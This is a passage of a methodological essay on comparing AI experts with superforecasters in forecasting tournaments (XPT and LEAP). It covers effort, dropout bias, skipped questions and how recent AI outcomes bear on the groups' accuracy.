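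Experts and superforecasters may also benefit from extra time to different degrees. An AI researcher might already know most of what she needs, whereas a generalist has to look it up. The next example assumes that each doubling of time improves experts' scores by 0.005 and superforecasters' scores by 0.015. In the study itself, the experts score 0.200 after 44 minutes and the superforecasters score 0.190 after 90. The other two scores are calculated from the assumed benefits.

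| | 44 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| Superforecasters | 0.205 | 0.190 |

The experts are better by 0.005 at 44 minutes each, but the superforecasters are better by the same amount at 90 minutes each. A researcher who promises to "adjust for effort" therefore has to state the amount of effort to which the adjusted figure applies.

### Whether to equalise effort

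The argument for giving both groups the same time and pay is that it comes closer to isolating ability. If superforecasters win after working twice as long, the experts might have matched them given the same hours. Studies of whether AI expertise improves forecasts need to account for this difference, or they will confuse the effect of knowing about AI with the effect of having less time to forecast.

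But spending the same number of minutes does not make the two groups equally prepared. Specialists have already spent years reading about the subject, which a survey timer does not record, and that reading is a large part of what makes them experts. The same fee also gives the groups different incentives. $83 may be too little to matter to a senior researcher at an AI company, while a retired superforecaster might find it generous.

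Forcing people to change how much time they spend could also alter who takes part. Murphy and colleagues warn that long surveys discourage participation. If LEAP required 90 minutes from everyone, the busiest experts would probably leave first, which would replace a difference in effort with a difference in selection. Capping everyone at 44 minutes would lose fewer people, but it would stop superforecasters from doing the patient research that may have made them accurate.

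An official choosing between the two panels mostly needs to know how accurate each is at its usual level of effort. If LEAP's experts spend 44 minutes on a survey in practice, the official will not receive the forecasts they would have made in 90 minutes. Because LEAP exists to inform policymakers, comparing the groups at their usual effort is the better default, provided that the organisers publish each group's times alongside its scores.

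The official still has a reason to care about the effect of time, because an organiser can pay experts to spend longer. At their implied hourly rate, another 46 minutes would cost about $174 per expert per survey, or $59,000 for all 339. That would be worth considering if the experts trailed only because they hurried, but if extra time didn't help them, the official could save the money and consult the superforecasters.

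### Randomising effort within each group

To find out how much effort matters, organisers can vary it at random among experts and, separately, among superforecasters. They should enrol everyone on the same terms before assigning effort levels. Varying the payment offered in invitations would instead show who can be persuaded to join. Half of each group might get up to 45 minutes for a survey, including research, while the other half must spend at least 90. The four average scores would replace the assumed values in a table like the one above with measured ones.

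Minimum times are hard to enforce because people can leave a page open without working. Organisers could instead require tasks that take time, such as finding a historical base rate, citing two sources and returning the next day to reconsider the forecast. ForecastBench's superforecasters recorded the search terms they used and the web pages they found useful, and researchers could use a similar log to check whether the longer condition led to more research. When comparing scores, researchers should keep everyone in the condition they were randomly assigned, even those who ignored the instructions, because removing them would leave only the diligent people in the longer condition.

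In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) show that forecasters will accept random assignment in a long tournament. Over eight months, they randomly assigned 547 participants to see historical data, to see the data with a statistical model's forecast, or to adjust the model. Participants had to make at least five forecasts a week. Among skilled forecasters, those who could see the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who saw only the data. Organisers therefore need to record the tools each group can use as well as the time it spends, since access to better tools can also create a gap in accuracy.

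The main obstacle to measuring the effect of extra time is the small number of participants. Suppose that people's average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. If LEAP split its 339 experts into two halves, the margin of error on the effect would be about ±0.017. For 60 superforecasters split the same way, it would be about ±0.04. Neither group would be large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.01.

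LEAP could do better by randomising questions instead of people. In each survey, the software would pick two of the six questions at random for each participant and ask for extra research on them. Every participant would then supply both kinds of forecast, so differences in skill between people would cancel out. Because the chosen questions would vary between participants, researchers could also adjust for how hard each question was.

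After twelve surveys, each person would have 24 forecasts with extra research and 48 without. If single-question scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 after adjusting for question difficulty, the margin of error would be about ±0.005 for the experts and ±0.013 for the superforecasters. This assumes that everyone answers every question, and that every question is yes-or-no and has resolved. Many LEAP questions run to 2030 or later, so organisers would want to use short-range ones.

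With this design, a busy expert might make time for the extra research on two questions by rushing the other four, which would make the benefit of research look larger than it is. The organisers could detect this by leaving some surveys, chosen at random for each person, without any extra requirement and checking whether forecasts in those surveys are better than forecasts on the other four questions.

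Researchers can randomise pay in a similar way, for instance by doubling the accuracy bonus on two questions in each survey. If scores on those questions improved and people also spent longer on them, the larger bonus probably led them to do more work. If scores improved but the time spent did not change, better concentration or more candid answers would be likelier explanations, and requiring people to spend longer would be the wrong remedy.

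## Dealing with participants who drop out or skip questions

In any long study, some participants leave early and others stay but skip questions. Either can change a group's average score even if nobody's forecasting gets better or worse. The greatest threat to a comparison is differential attrition, in which people in the two groups drop out at different rates or for different reasons.

### How many people left

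The XPT lost about half of its experts but only a fifth of its superforecasters.

| Group | Started | Completed all four stages | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
| Everyone | 169 | 111 | 34% |

The numbers of finishers come from the 2025 article by Karger and colleagues, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of that article with the tournament's 2023 working paper. The working paper also gave an overall rate of roughly 34%.

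In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explained that the experts lacked the time to engage with every part of the tournament. Some participants have since described how their effort faded. One steadily lost motivation because everything took longer than expected, including a single pandemic forecast that took around 90 minutes. This participant felt that the team was just a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and teammates' feedback often arrived more than a week later, when the participant had forgotten their reasoning and had to work from notes.

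Another participant pointed out that people had already been taking part for months when the experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments, and that the organisers no longer required anyone to post in the forum. A third sometimes found the tournament tedious but kept going because of commitment, a belief in forecasting and the prospect of being paid.

These are only a few people's memories, but they suggest that the dropout rate understates the problem, because someone can complete every stage while doing very little in the last one. In the data, a tired participant who leaves an old forecast alone looks the same as one who reconsiders it carefully and decides to keep it.

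LEAP has kept more of its experts than the XPT did. According to Murphy and colleagues, the number who completed a survey fell by 23% from the first round to the second, but by only 4% from the second to the third. Perhaps those who found the surveys too much work stopped early. The eighth round, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both rounds. LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of its 339 experts (60%) were still answering after nine months, compared with 49% of the XPT's experts after four.

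This comparison slightly favours LEAP, because a LEAP member could miss several surveys in between and still count, whereas an XPT finisher had to complete every stage. The falls of 23% and 4% may also understate how many people left. If 100 experts complete one survey and 96 complete the next, four may have left, or 20 may have left while 16 others joined or came back. Organisers should therefore publish the number who left as well as the change in the total.

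### How dropout creates an accuracy gap

Suppose experts and superforecasters are equally skilled. In each group, half would average a Brier score of 0.15 and half 0.25, so both groups would average 0.20 if everyone stayed. Then 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters drop out, as in the XPT.

| Who leaves first | Experts who stay | Superforecasters who stay | Gap (experts − superforecasters) |
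|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker forecasters | 0.150 | 0.188 | −0.038 |
| The stronger forecasters | 0.250 | 0.212 | +0.038 |

If the weaker forecasters leave first, all the weaker experts drop out, and every remaining expert scores 0.15. Of every 100 superforecasters, 50 strong and 31 weak ones remain, averaging (50 × 0.15 + 31 × 0.25)/81 = 0.188. Readers would conclude that experts forecast better. If the stronger forecasters leave first, the same dropout rates make the superforecasters look better by the same amount.

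Real dropout is less clear-cut. Suppose that 60% of the weaker experts and 42% of the stronger ones leave, which keeps the overall expert dropout rate at 51%, while weaker and stronger superforecasters leave at the same rate. The remaining experts would average 0.191 and the remaining superforecasters 0.200. The distortion is smaller, at about 0.01, but still enough to decide a close comparison.

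The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, warns that dropout can bias a study even when both groups lose the same share of participants, if the link between leaving and results differs between the groups. Suppose 30% of each imaginary group leaves, starting with the weakest experts and the strongest superforecasters. The experts would then score 0.179 and the superforecasters 0.221, a wider gap than either gap in the table.

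It is hard to predict whether stronger or weaker forecasters are more likely to drop out. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) attributes roughly a tenth of the Good Judgment Project's advantage over its rivals to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, which suggests that organisers can retain strong forecasters if they try. But the best-informed AI experts may also have the most demanding jobs, and so drop out first. The XPT's organisers could check, because people who left early had already made forecasts. They could compare the first-round scores of people who left and people who stayed on the questions that have resolved, separately for experts and superforecasters.

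### Medians that move when nobody changes their mind

Dropout can also look like persuasion. Suppose 31 experts estimate the chance of some catastrophe. Fourteen say 3%, three say 6% and fourteen say 10%, so the median is 6%. Then six who said 3% and ten who said 10% leave, which is about the XPT's dropout rate for experts. Eight of the remaining 15 say 3%, so the median halves to 3% although nobody has changed their forecast. The mean falls less, from 6.5% to 5.5%.

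Something like this might have happened to the AI experts' median for extinction from AI, which seems to have fallen from 6% to 3% during the tournament. The 3% is the published result. The 6% is less certain because Karger gave it from memory in the interview, and he may have confused it with experts' estimates of extinction from any cause, which he also gave as 6%.

If the median did start at 6%, dropout could explain part of the fall but probably not all of it. The published medians come from 29 of the 32 AI experts and 88 of the 89 superforecasters. Only 72 superforecasters finished the tournament, so the medians must include forecasts by people who left early. At most three AI experts are missing from the 3% figure, and in the imaginary group of 31, losing three of the people who said 10% would lower the median from 6% only to 4.5%.

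Karger thinks dropout was "a big problem" for measuring how much people changed their minds, but he isn't very worried about its effect on the overall forecasts. He reasons that participants gave independent forecasts at the start and those who stayed barely changed their forecasts, so the final numbers should be close to what the full groups would have given.

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the tournament's report in 2024. In its summary, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, it asked whether the researchers had adequately considered possible attrition bias. The 2025 article did not add a formal analysis of this bias, and it contains less about dropout than the working paper did.

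Karger's argument holds up well for the headline medians, mainly because they include nearly everyone, but it is weaker for changes of mind. He worries that the tournament underestimated how much participants would have updated had they all stayed, but he also suspects that those who left wouldn't have updated much anyway. If he is right about those who left, the average change among those who stayed overestimates the average for the whole group. Nobody can check this, because those who left never made later forecasts. Reusing their early forecasts as final ones amounts to assuming that they reconsidered and didn't change their minds.

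Karger's reassurance about the medians also doesn't extend to accuracy. A group's median can stay the same while its average Brier score changes by several hundredths, as in the example of the equally skilled groups. The Unjournal's question therefore still matters for any comparison that scores only the people who finished.

### Correcting for dropout

Organisers can avoid most of the problem by scoring everyone's first forecasts. In the XPT, participants made these alone, before teamwork began and before many people had dropped out. But first forecasts measure accuracy without discussion or updating. A researcher who uses them to judge which group's final forecasts are better must assume that the later stages would have helped both groups equally. That assumption is doubtful for superforecasters, because many of them earned their title partly by updating often.

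Because forecasts in the XPT changed so little, Karger considers the initial ones very valuable. So for a later project on nuclear risk, his team chose to survey 100 experts, and perhaps survey them again, instead of bringing them together on a website for four months.

To measure changes of mind, researchers can compare answers from only the people who responded every time. LEAP did this with its repeated question about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade and 8 for a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Dropouts can't have caused these rises, but applying the results to the whole panel assumes that members who left would have changed their forecasts in the same way. Someone who had lost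 interest in AI might be more likely both to quit and to lower their forecast.

The XPT's organisers made the same check on its estimates of biological risk, which they collected in separate surveys before and after the tournament. The first survey had 89 superforecasters and 14 experts on biological risks, and the second had 73 and 7. Williams and the institute report that the main changes between the surveys remained when they counted only people who had completed both. The main changes were therefore not due to people dropping out, but seven experts are too few to show much about experts in general.

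Scoring only the participants who stayed does not correct an estimated accuracy gap, because it would produce the same distorted scores shown in the table of equally skilled groups.

Another option is to weight the people who stay by one divided by their estimated chance of staying. LEAP used similar weighting to account for experts who never joined, but organisers have much more information about people who drop out, including how they answered the early questions, how long they took and how much they wrote.

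Suppose that half of 80 experts worked hard in the first round and half hurried. Of the 40 hard workers, 30 stay, with an average score of 0.16. Of the 40 who hurried, ten stay, with an average score of 0.22. The plain average for those who stay is 0.175. Weighting restores the original balance by counting each remaining hard worker as 1.33 people and each remaining hurried expert as four, which gives an average of 0.19. This method assumes that, among people with similar early records, those who left would have scored about the same as those who stayed. It fails if, for example, the hurried experts who left were too busy building AI systems to continue and knew more than the hurried experts who stayed. Weighting also can't represent a group if all its members leave, because nobody remains to weight.

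### Trimming the group that lost fewer people

Researchers who don't want to assume that participants who drop out resemble those who stay can calculate Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee developed to evaluate a job-training programme. They trim the group with less dropout until the same share of both groups remains, once by removing that group's best results and once by removing its worst, to get the two bounds.

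In the XPT, 49% of the experts finished. If each group is ranked by persistence, with those who stayed above those who left, these experts are the most persistent 49% of their group. A fair comparison needs the most persistent 49% of the superforecasters, which is 43 people. All 43 are among the 72 superforecasters who finished, but nobody knows which of the 72 they are. The researcher therefore makes the comparison twice, once without the 29 superforecasters who scored best and once without the 29 who scored worst.

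In this made-up calculation, the experts who finished have an average score of 0.19. Of the 72 superforecasters who finished, 36 score 0.15 and the other 36 score 0.25.

| Superforecasters removed | Average of those left | Gap (experts − superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | −0.010 |
| The best 29 | 0.234 | −0.044 |
| The worst 29 | 0.166 | +0.024 |

The untrimmed result favours the experts by 0.010. After trimming, the true gap between equally persistent people could be anywhere from 0.044 in the experts' favour to 0.024 in the superforecasters' favour, so the comparison can't show which group is better. The bounds are wide because the researcher has to discard 40% of the superforecasters who finished. If 70% of the experts had stayed, the researcher would have had to discard only 13%.

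Even so, trimming gives a range for the gap only 0.068 wide, whereas worst-case bounds would give one 0.70 wide (0.51 for the missing experts plus 0.19 for the missing superforecasters).

The narrower range applies only to the most persistent half of each group, not to experts and superforecasters as a whole. In a randomised trial like the one Lee studied, random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so trimming can isolate the effect of the programme. Experts and superforecasters differ from the start, so trimming deals with their unequal dropout rates but doesn't remove the differences that came from recruitment or effort.

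### Questions that people skip

Most XPT participants did not answer all the questions. Karger explained that the organisers asked each person to forecast a random subset, plus all the questions about the main existential risks, but did not require anyone to finish. Of the 14 questions about biological risks, for instance, three were compulsory and 11 optional, and some had only a few expert answers. He now thinks the tournament should have asked fewer questions.

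When forecasters choose which questions to answer, one of two equally skilled forecasters can look much better than the other. Suppose both would score 0.25 on hard questions and 0.05 on easy ones. An expert who enjoys a challenge answers eight hard questions and two easy ones, and averages 0.21. A superforecaster who answers two hard questions and eight easy ones averages 0.09. The difference of 0.12 comes entirely from which questions they chose.

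Dropout has the same effect when each round has new questions, as in LEAP. In another made-up case, experts and superforecasters both average 0.10 on the first round and 0.25 on a harder second round. All the superforecasters answer both rounds, but 23% of the experts leave after the first, and those who leave forecast as well as those who stay. Pooling all the answers gives the superforecasters an average of 0.175 and the experts an average of (100 × 0.10 + 77 × 0.25)/177 = 0.165. The experts appear to lead by 0.01 only because dropout left them with fewer answers from the hard round. Averaging each group's scores within each question before averaging across questions removes this error.

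Researchers who want to compare individuals can score each forecast relative to other people's forecasts on the same question:

relative score = own Brier score − average Brier score on that question.

The two forecasters who chose different questions would now both get zero if the average participant scores 0.25 on the hard questions and 0.05 on the easy ones. A negative number means the forecaster did better than average.

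Relative scores depend on who else answered. If only specialists attempt a technical question, and they average 0.15, someone who scores 0.18 looks slightly worse than average. If everyone had attempted it and averaged 0.25, the same forecast would have looked good. A statistical model can correct for this by estimating each person's skill and each question's difficulty together, using the many questions that participants have in common. Such a model usually assumes that a hard question is harder by the same amount for everyone, which is unlikely when some participants work in the field and others don't.

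People also distort the comparison when they choose questions they are unusually good at. A chip designer who forecasts only chip prices may earn excellent relative scores that reveal little about her judgment on AI and drug discovery. This matters to someone who wants to know how AI experts perform across the whole set of questions, but hardly to an official who would consult her only about chips. In LEAP, the opposite happens when members skip a question because they have inside information. The people who know most about that question are then missing from its results, and adjusting the scores of those who did answer cannot recover what the missing people knew.

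Assigning questions at random stops participants from choosing their own and gives each of them a shorter list. Experts and superforecasters then answer questions of about the same difficulty, as long as they answer the ones they are assigned. In the XPT they often didn't, which reintroduced self-selection. Organisers can show the extent of this problem by publishing, for each question, how many members of each group were asked to forecast it and how many did.

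Researchers can also remove the advantage of skipping hard questions by filling each blank with the typical participant's score on that question, so that everyone's average covers the same questions. Using the score of the group's *median forecast* would be a mistake, because that forecast usually beats most individuals and participants could improve their averages by leaving questions blank.

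## Judging whether a reported accuracy gap reflects skill

Someone who reads that AI experts forecast AI better than superforecasters usually sees only the final scores. Recruitment, effort and dropout all affect those scores, and the reader has to infer how much. The XPT is a useful example because its experts and superforecasters tied overall, but the experts did much better on AI.

### The XPT's first scores

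In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the tournament's 2022 forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The researchers also scored a sample of educated members of the public for comparison.

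The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

The AI questions looked quite different. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four of them. Three concern AI systems' scores on standard tests, and the fourth concerns a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

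| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event that happened, these probabilities give average Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both groups did badly, since answering 50% to all four questions would have scored 0.25. The experts' lead of about 0.23 is large, but it comes from four questions. Averaged over all 38, it would be only about 0.025, so a large gap on AI is compatible with a tie overall.

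Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A habit of expecting little change therefore led to good scores on much of the tournament but very poor scores on the AI questions. Superforecasters may well have picked up that habit from geopolitical questions, where little usually changes.

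### How selection on views can look like skill

The invented panel of 1,000 experts used earlier to explain non-response bias also shows how recruitment alone can produce a lead in accuracy. A quarter of the experts expect fast progress and give a milestone a 40% chance. The rest give it 10% and are half as likely to respond. The table gives the average Brier score in each case.

| | Everyone invited | Those who answered |
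|---|---|---|
| The milestone is reached | 0.698 | 0.630 |
| The milestone is not reached | 0.048 | 0.070 |

Each person's forecast is the same in both columns, but a reader would probably credit the experts' knowledge of AI after seeing the first column and conclude from the second that the experts had fallen for hype.

Over-recruiting the fast-progress experts improves accuracy on average whenever the milestone's true probability is above 25%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the true probability is 17.5%, which is what the whole group would forecast on average, over-recruiting them slightly reduces accuracy over many unrelated milestones. On any single milestone that happens, though, its effect still looks like skill.

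Similar arithmetic suggests how much selection it would take to produce the XPT's AI result. Suppose that in both populations, bullish people would have given the four outcomes 40% and everyone else 5%. For the group averages to be 9.7% and 24.6%, about 13% of the superforecasters and 56% of the experts must have been bullish. If the two populations had the same mix, bullish experts must have been about eight times as likely as other experts to end up in the tournament.

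In LEAP, experts with EA ties had a relative joining rate of 2.4, one of the larger imbalances its staff could measure. The same factor in this example would raise the experts' average from 9.7% to 14.5%, accounting for about a third of the gap. The XPT's open call may have selected people more strongly than LEAP's lists did, and other made-up forecasts would give other factors. On these numbers, though, uneven recruitment could easily explain part of the experts' lead but would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

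### What each explanation predicts

The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more, because the tournament recruited people who expected fast progress, or because the groups differed in effort or dropout. All of these explanations fit the four outcomes, so telling them apart requires looking at what else each one implies.

If knowledge explained the AI experts' lead, they should also have beaten the XPT's nuclear and climate specialists on AI questions, and should have had no such lead on other subjects. They should have been better at telling which tests AI would master quickly and which would take longer. The published figures show little sign of that. Both groups thought the QuALITY result the most likely of the four and the Olympiad gold the least likely, and the experts' probabilities were two to four times higher on every question. A fairer test would need an AI question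 on which progress stalled, to see whether the experts had lower expectations there.

Outside AI, knowing the field doesn't seem to have helped much. Climate experts were further off than superforecasters on two questions. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The tournament had only nine climate experts, so this is weak evidence about climate experts in general.

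A recruitment effect would produce a different pattern. If the XPT attracted people who expect fast AI progress, its experts should have leaned that way on *every* AI question and done worse where progress fell short of expectations. Experts on pandemics or nuclear weapons who answered the same open call should have leaned the same way, as should the few superforecasters who had attended an EA meetup. The accuracy gap should also shrink when organisers recruit differently. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts fit a broader version of this explanation, in which the call attracted people who expect all kinds of technology to advance quickly, but they fit the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change equally well.

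The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This might suggest that inviting too many risk-concerned people did not inflate the experts' scores, since they seem to have forecast no better than sceptics.

That reasoning is fairly good for overall accuracy, but it doesn't apply to the AI questions, because the tournament could have over-recruited optimists about AI capabilities whose views on extinction varied widely. The accuracy measure also combines subjects, so an average lead of 0.23 on four AI questions disappears if the same people do worse by just 0.03 on each of the other 34. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly might do that much worse on them.

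The correlation also describes only people who took part. In the extreme case, every expert who joined would expect fast progress, and the panel's data could not reveal the bias because it would include no experts who expected slow progress. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.15, so a weak link could have gone undetected. A better check would use only the AI questions and test whether accuracy correlates with forecasts of AI progress, separately for experts and superforecasters.

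Differences in effort are the least promising explanation for the experts' lead. The superforecasters were much more likely to finish the tournament, and they put in more time in the institute's later projects. If extra work improves forecasts, it should have helped the superforecasters on every subject. Effort could explain the AI result only if the experts worked unusually hard on the AI questions. The organisers could check this from the number of updates and the length of the written reasons.

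Dropout is harder to dismiss because half the experts left. If the experts who got bored and left were the ones who expected slow progress, the experts' lead on AI should be bigger in the final forecasts than in the first ones, which participants made before most of the departures. Skipped questions could have a similar effect, since an expert who followed the MATH test closely was presumably keener to answer the question about it than one who had never heard of it.

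### How far effort explains the public's deficit

Differences in effort are a much more plausible explanation when the comparison is with the public, whose members did not have months of discussion and teamwork. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for part of LEAP's public sample, and they correlated these scores with people's answers to each LEAP question. If carelessness makes the public expect slower AI progress than experts do, the more accurate members of the public should forecast faster progress, closer to what the experts expect.

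Members with better accuracy records expected less progress on AI-discovered drugs, AI's electricity use, driverless taxis and the Millennium Prize Problems, but gave higher forecasts for investment in AI and for AI companions. The strongest correlation was 0.27, which means that past accuracy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how people's forecasts ranked on that question.

LEAP's check does not address the public's deficit of 1.82 standard deviations in the XPT, because the check examines what people predicted and the XPT figure measures how accurate they were. The check also compares members of the public with each other, so it would not detect hurrying if nearly all of them hurried.

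The kind of questions that resolved gives a reason to think effort mattered quite a lot, because on questions about rare events, modest carelessness can look like a large gap in knowledge. Suppose an expert gives 5% to an unlikely event that then doesn't happen. The expert's Brier score is 0.0025, while someone who answers 50% without thinking scores 0.25, a hundred times worse. If the public matched the experts on four out of five such questions and answered 50% on the fifth, its average score would be 0.052, about twenty times the experts' score.

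Researchers could test whether careless answers explain the gap by excluding answers of exactly 50%, or by scoring the public's median forecast, which would change little even if a fifth of participants answered carelessly. Rewards for accuracy improved the public's forecasts in the experiment Karger described, so effort and incentives probably explain a fair share of the public's deficit in the XPT. But nobody has measured how much, and the only convincing way to find out would be to give a public sample the same prizes and the same four months.

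### Newer outcomes from LEAP

LEAP provides newer evidence, though most of its longer-range questions have not yet reached their deadlines. In late 2025 its panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

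The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each. With so few problems, the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score is about ±24 percentage points, and because the question asks for the highest score by any model, one lucky run can determine the answer.

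Another question was about the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The evaluation group METR publishes this figure. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, whereas in 2022 they had expected slower progress.

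LEAP asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered that survey (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The table shows the spread of the experts' forecasts and the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP.

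| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at the 25th percentile | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Expert at the 75th percentile | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

Murphy and colleagues describe the superforecasters' and the public's forecasts as largely similar to the experts' at all three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports median forecasts for 2030 of 20.5% among superforecasters and 20.4% among experts.

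Within fifteen months, AI had helped solve two of the problems. The first was OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, a proof that the equations describing how fluids move can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) comes with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts the proof's length at around 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture.

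Even so, the question may not resolve as "yes" for 2027. Under LEAP's rules, it does so only if there are credible reports *by the Clay Mathematics Institute* that a solution has been found by AI or by people who testify to substantial help from it. If AI assisted people, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The OpenAI proof should pass easily. The Riemann proof would take more discussion, because Alpöge guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

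The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* set three conditions before the institute will consider a solution. A qualifying outlet must have published it, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. A solution from September 2026 can't meet the two-year condition before September 2028. Alpöge released his proof as code without a paper, so the two-year period may not have started for the Riemann hypothesis. To meet the condition by the end of 2030, either solution needs a qualifying publication by the end of 2028. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, came more than seven years after publication.

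LEAP's wording requires only a report that a solution has been found and doesn't mention the prize, so there is room for argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but also says that reaching the required human understanding will be arduous. A lenient judge might accept a statement like that by the end of 2027, while a strict one would wait for the full process.

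The choice greatly affects the scores, where lower is better. If the 2027 question resolves yes, the median expert's 10% scores 0.81 and Mayland's 2% scores 0.96. If it resolves no, they score 0.01 and almost zero. Mayland forecast 2% because he had read the Clay rules and noticed the two-year wait, and several other forecasters with low numbers gave the same reason. An expert who foresaw both proofs but didn't read the rules closely could therefore score worse than someone who expected neither. On this question, a low score for 2027 may mostly reflect patience in looking up the rules, and superforecasters spent about twice as long on LEAP's surveys as experts did.

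If the answer for 2030 turns out to be yes, the group medians of 20.4% and 20.5% will differ by less than 0.002 in Brier score. We will therefore learn almost nothing from this AI mathematics result about whether the typical expert or the typical superforecaster is better at forecasting AI. We will learn more about individuals, since a quarter of the experts gave 50% or higher. Among the public, if the correlation above holds, people with worse records elsewhere will tend to score better on this question.

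The large gap of 2022 has nearly vanished on these questions. That could be because the XPT's open call caused the gap, whereas LEAP recruited most of its experts from lists. Or the experts may have known something in 2022 that everyone had learned by 2025, once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. The superforecasters may also have corrected for their earlier misses. When the groups disagree, LEAP's experts still tend to expect more progress than the superforecasters.

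### Why several AI outcomes count as few tests

These outcomes and the XPT's make seven occasions on which AI beat the forecasts, but the seven are not independent. They all depend largely on one trend, the rapid improvement of large AI models, and a person who was right about that trend would have been right about nearly all of them.

Someone who knew nothing about AI in 2022 could have tossed a coin to decide whether to predict fast or slow progress. With a separate toss for each of four unrelated questions, the chance of getting all four right would be one in sixteen. If one trend determined all four answers, a person could use a single toss for all of them and have a one in two chance. Getting all four right would then be no stronger evidence of skill than getting one right.

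A standard formula puts a number on this. If the experts' lead on one question has an average correlation of *r* with their lead on another, then *n* questions are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With four questions and a made-up *r* of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. Forty such questions would still be worth only 1.24, and no number of them could ever be worth more than 1.25. Adding more tests of the same kind makes the result look firmer without making it much firmer.

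Margins of error often don't account for trends shared across questions. Researchers usually calculate the margin by resampling the participants, which shows how much the gap would vary with different people but treats the questions as fixed. To allow for shared trends, they should also resample the questions by subject, so that all the questions about AI benchmarks, for example, are included or left out together. With only a handful of subjects, the resulting margin will rightly be wide.

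Questions are more informative when AI capabilities could stay on trend and the outcome could still fall short of expectations. LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027. The median expert said 7.3%, while Mayland said 2.2% because he expected manufacturing and city-by-city regulation to slow the rollout. If the figure is near 2%, experts who simply lean towards fast progress will be less accurate on this question. In that case, if experts' high benchmark forecasts came from being well informed, they should also have been able to tell that driverless cars would spread more slowly. Questions about drug sales and hiring could serve the same purpose.

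### A procedure for new claims

A reader can apply the following checks, in order, to a new claim about experts and superforecasters. The XPT's AI result is the example.

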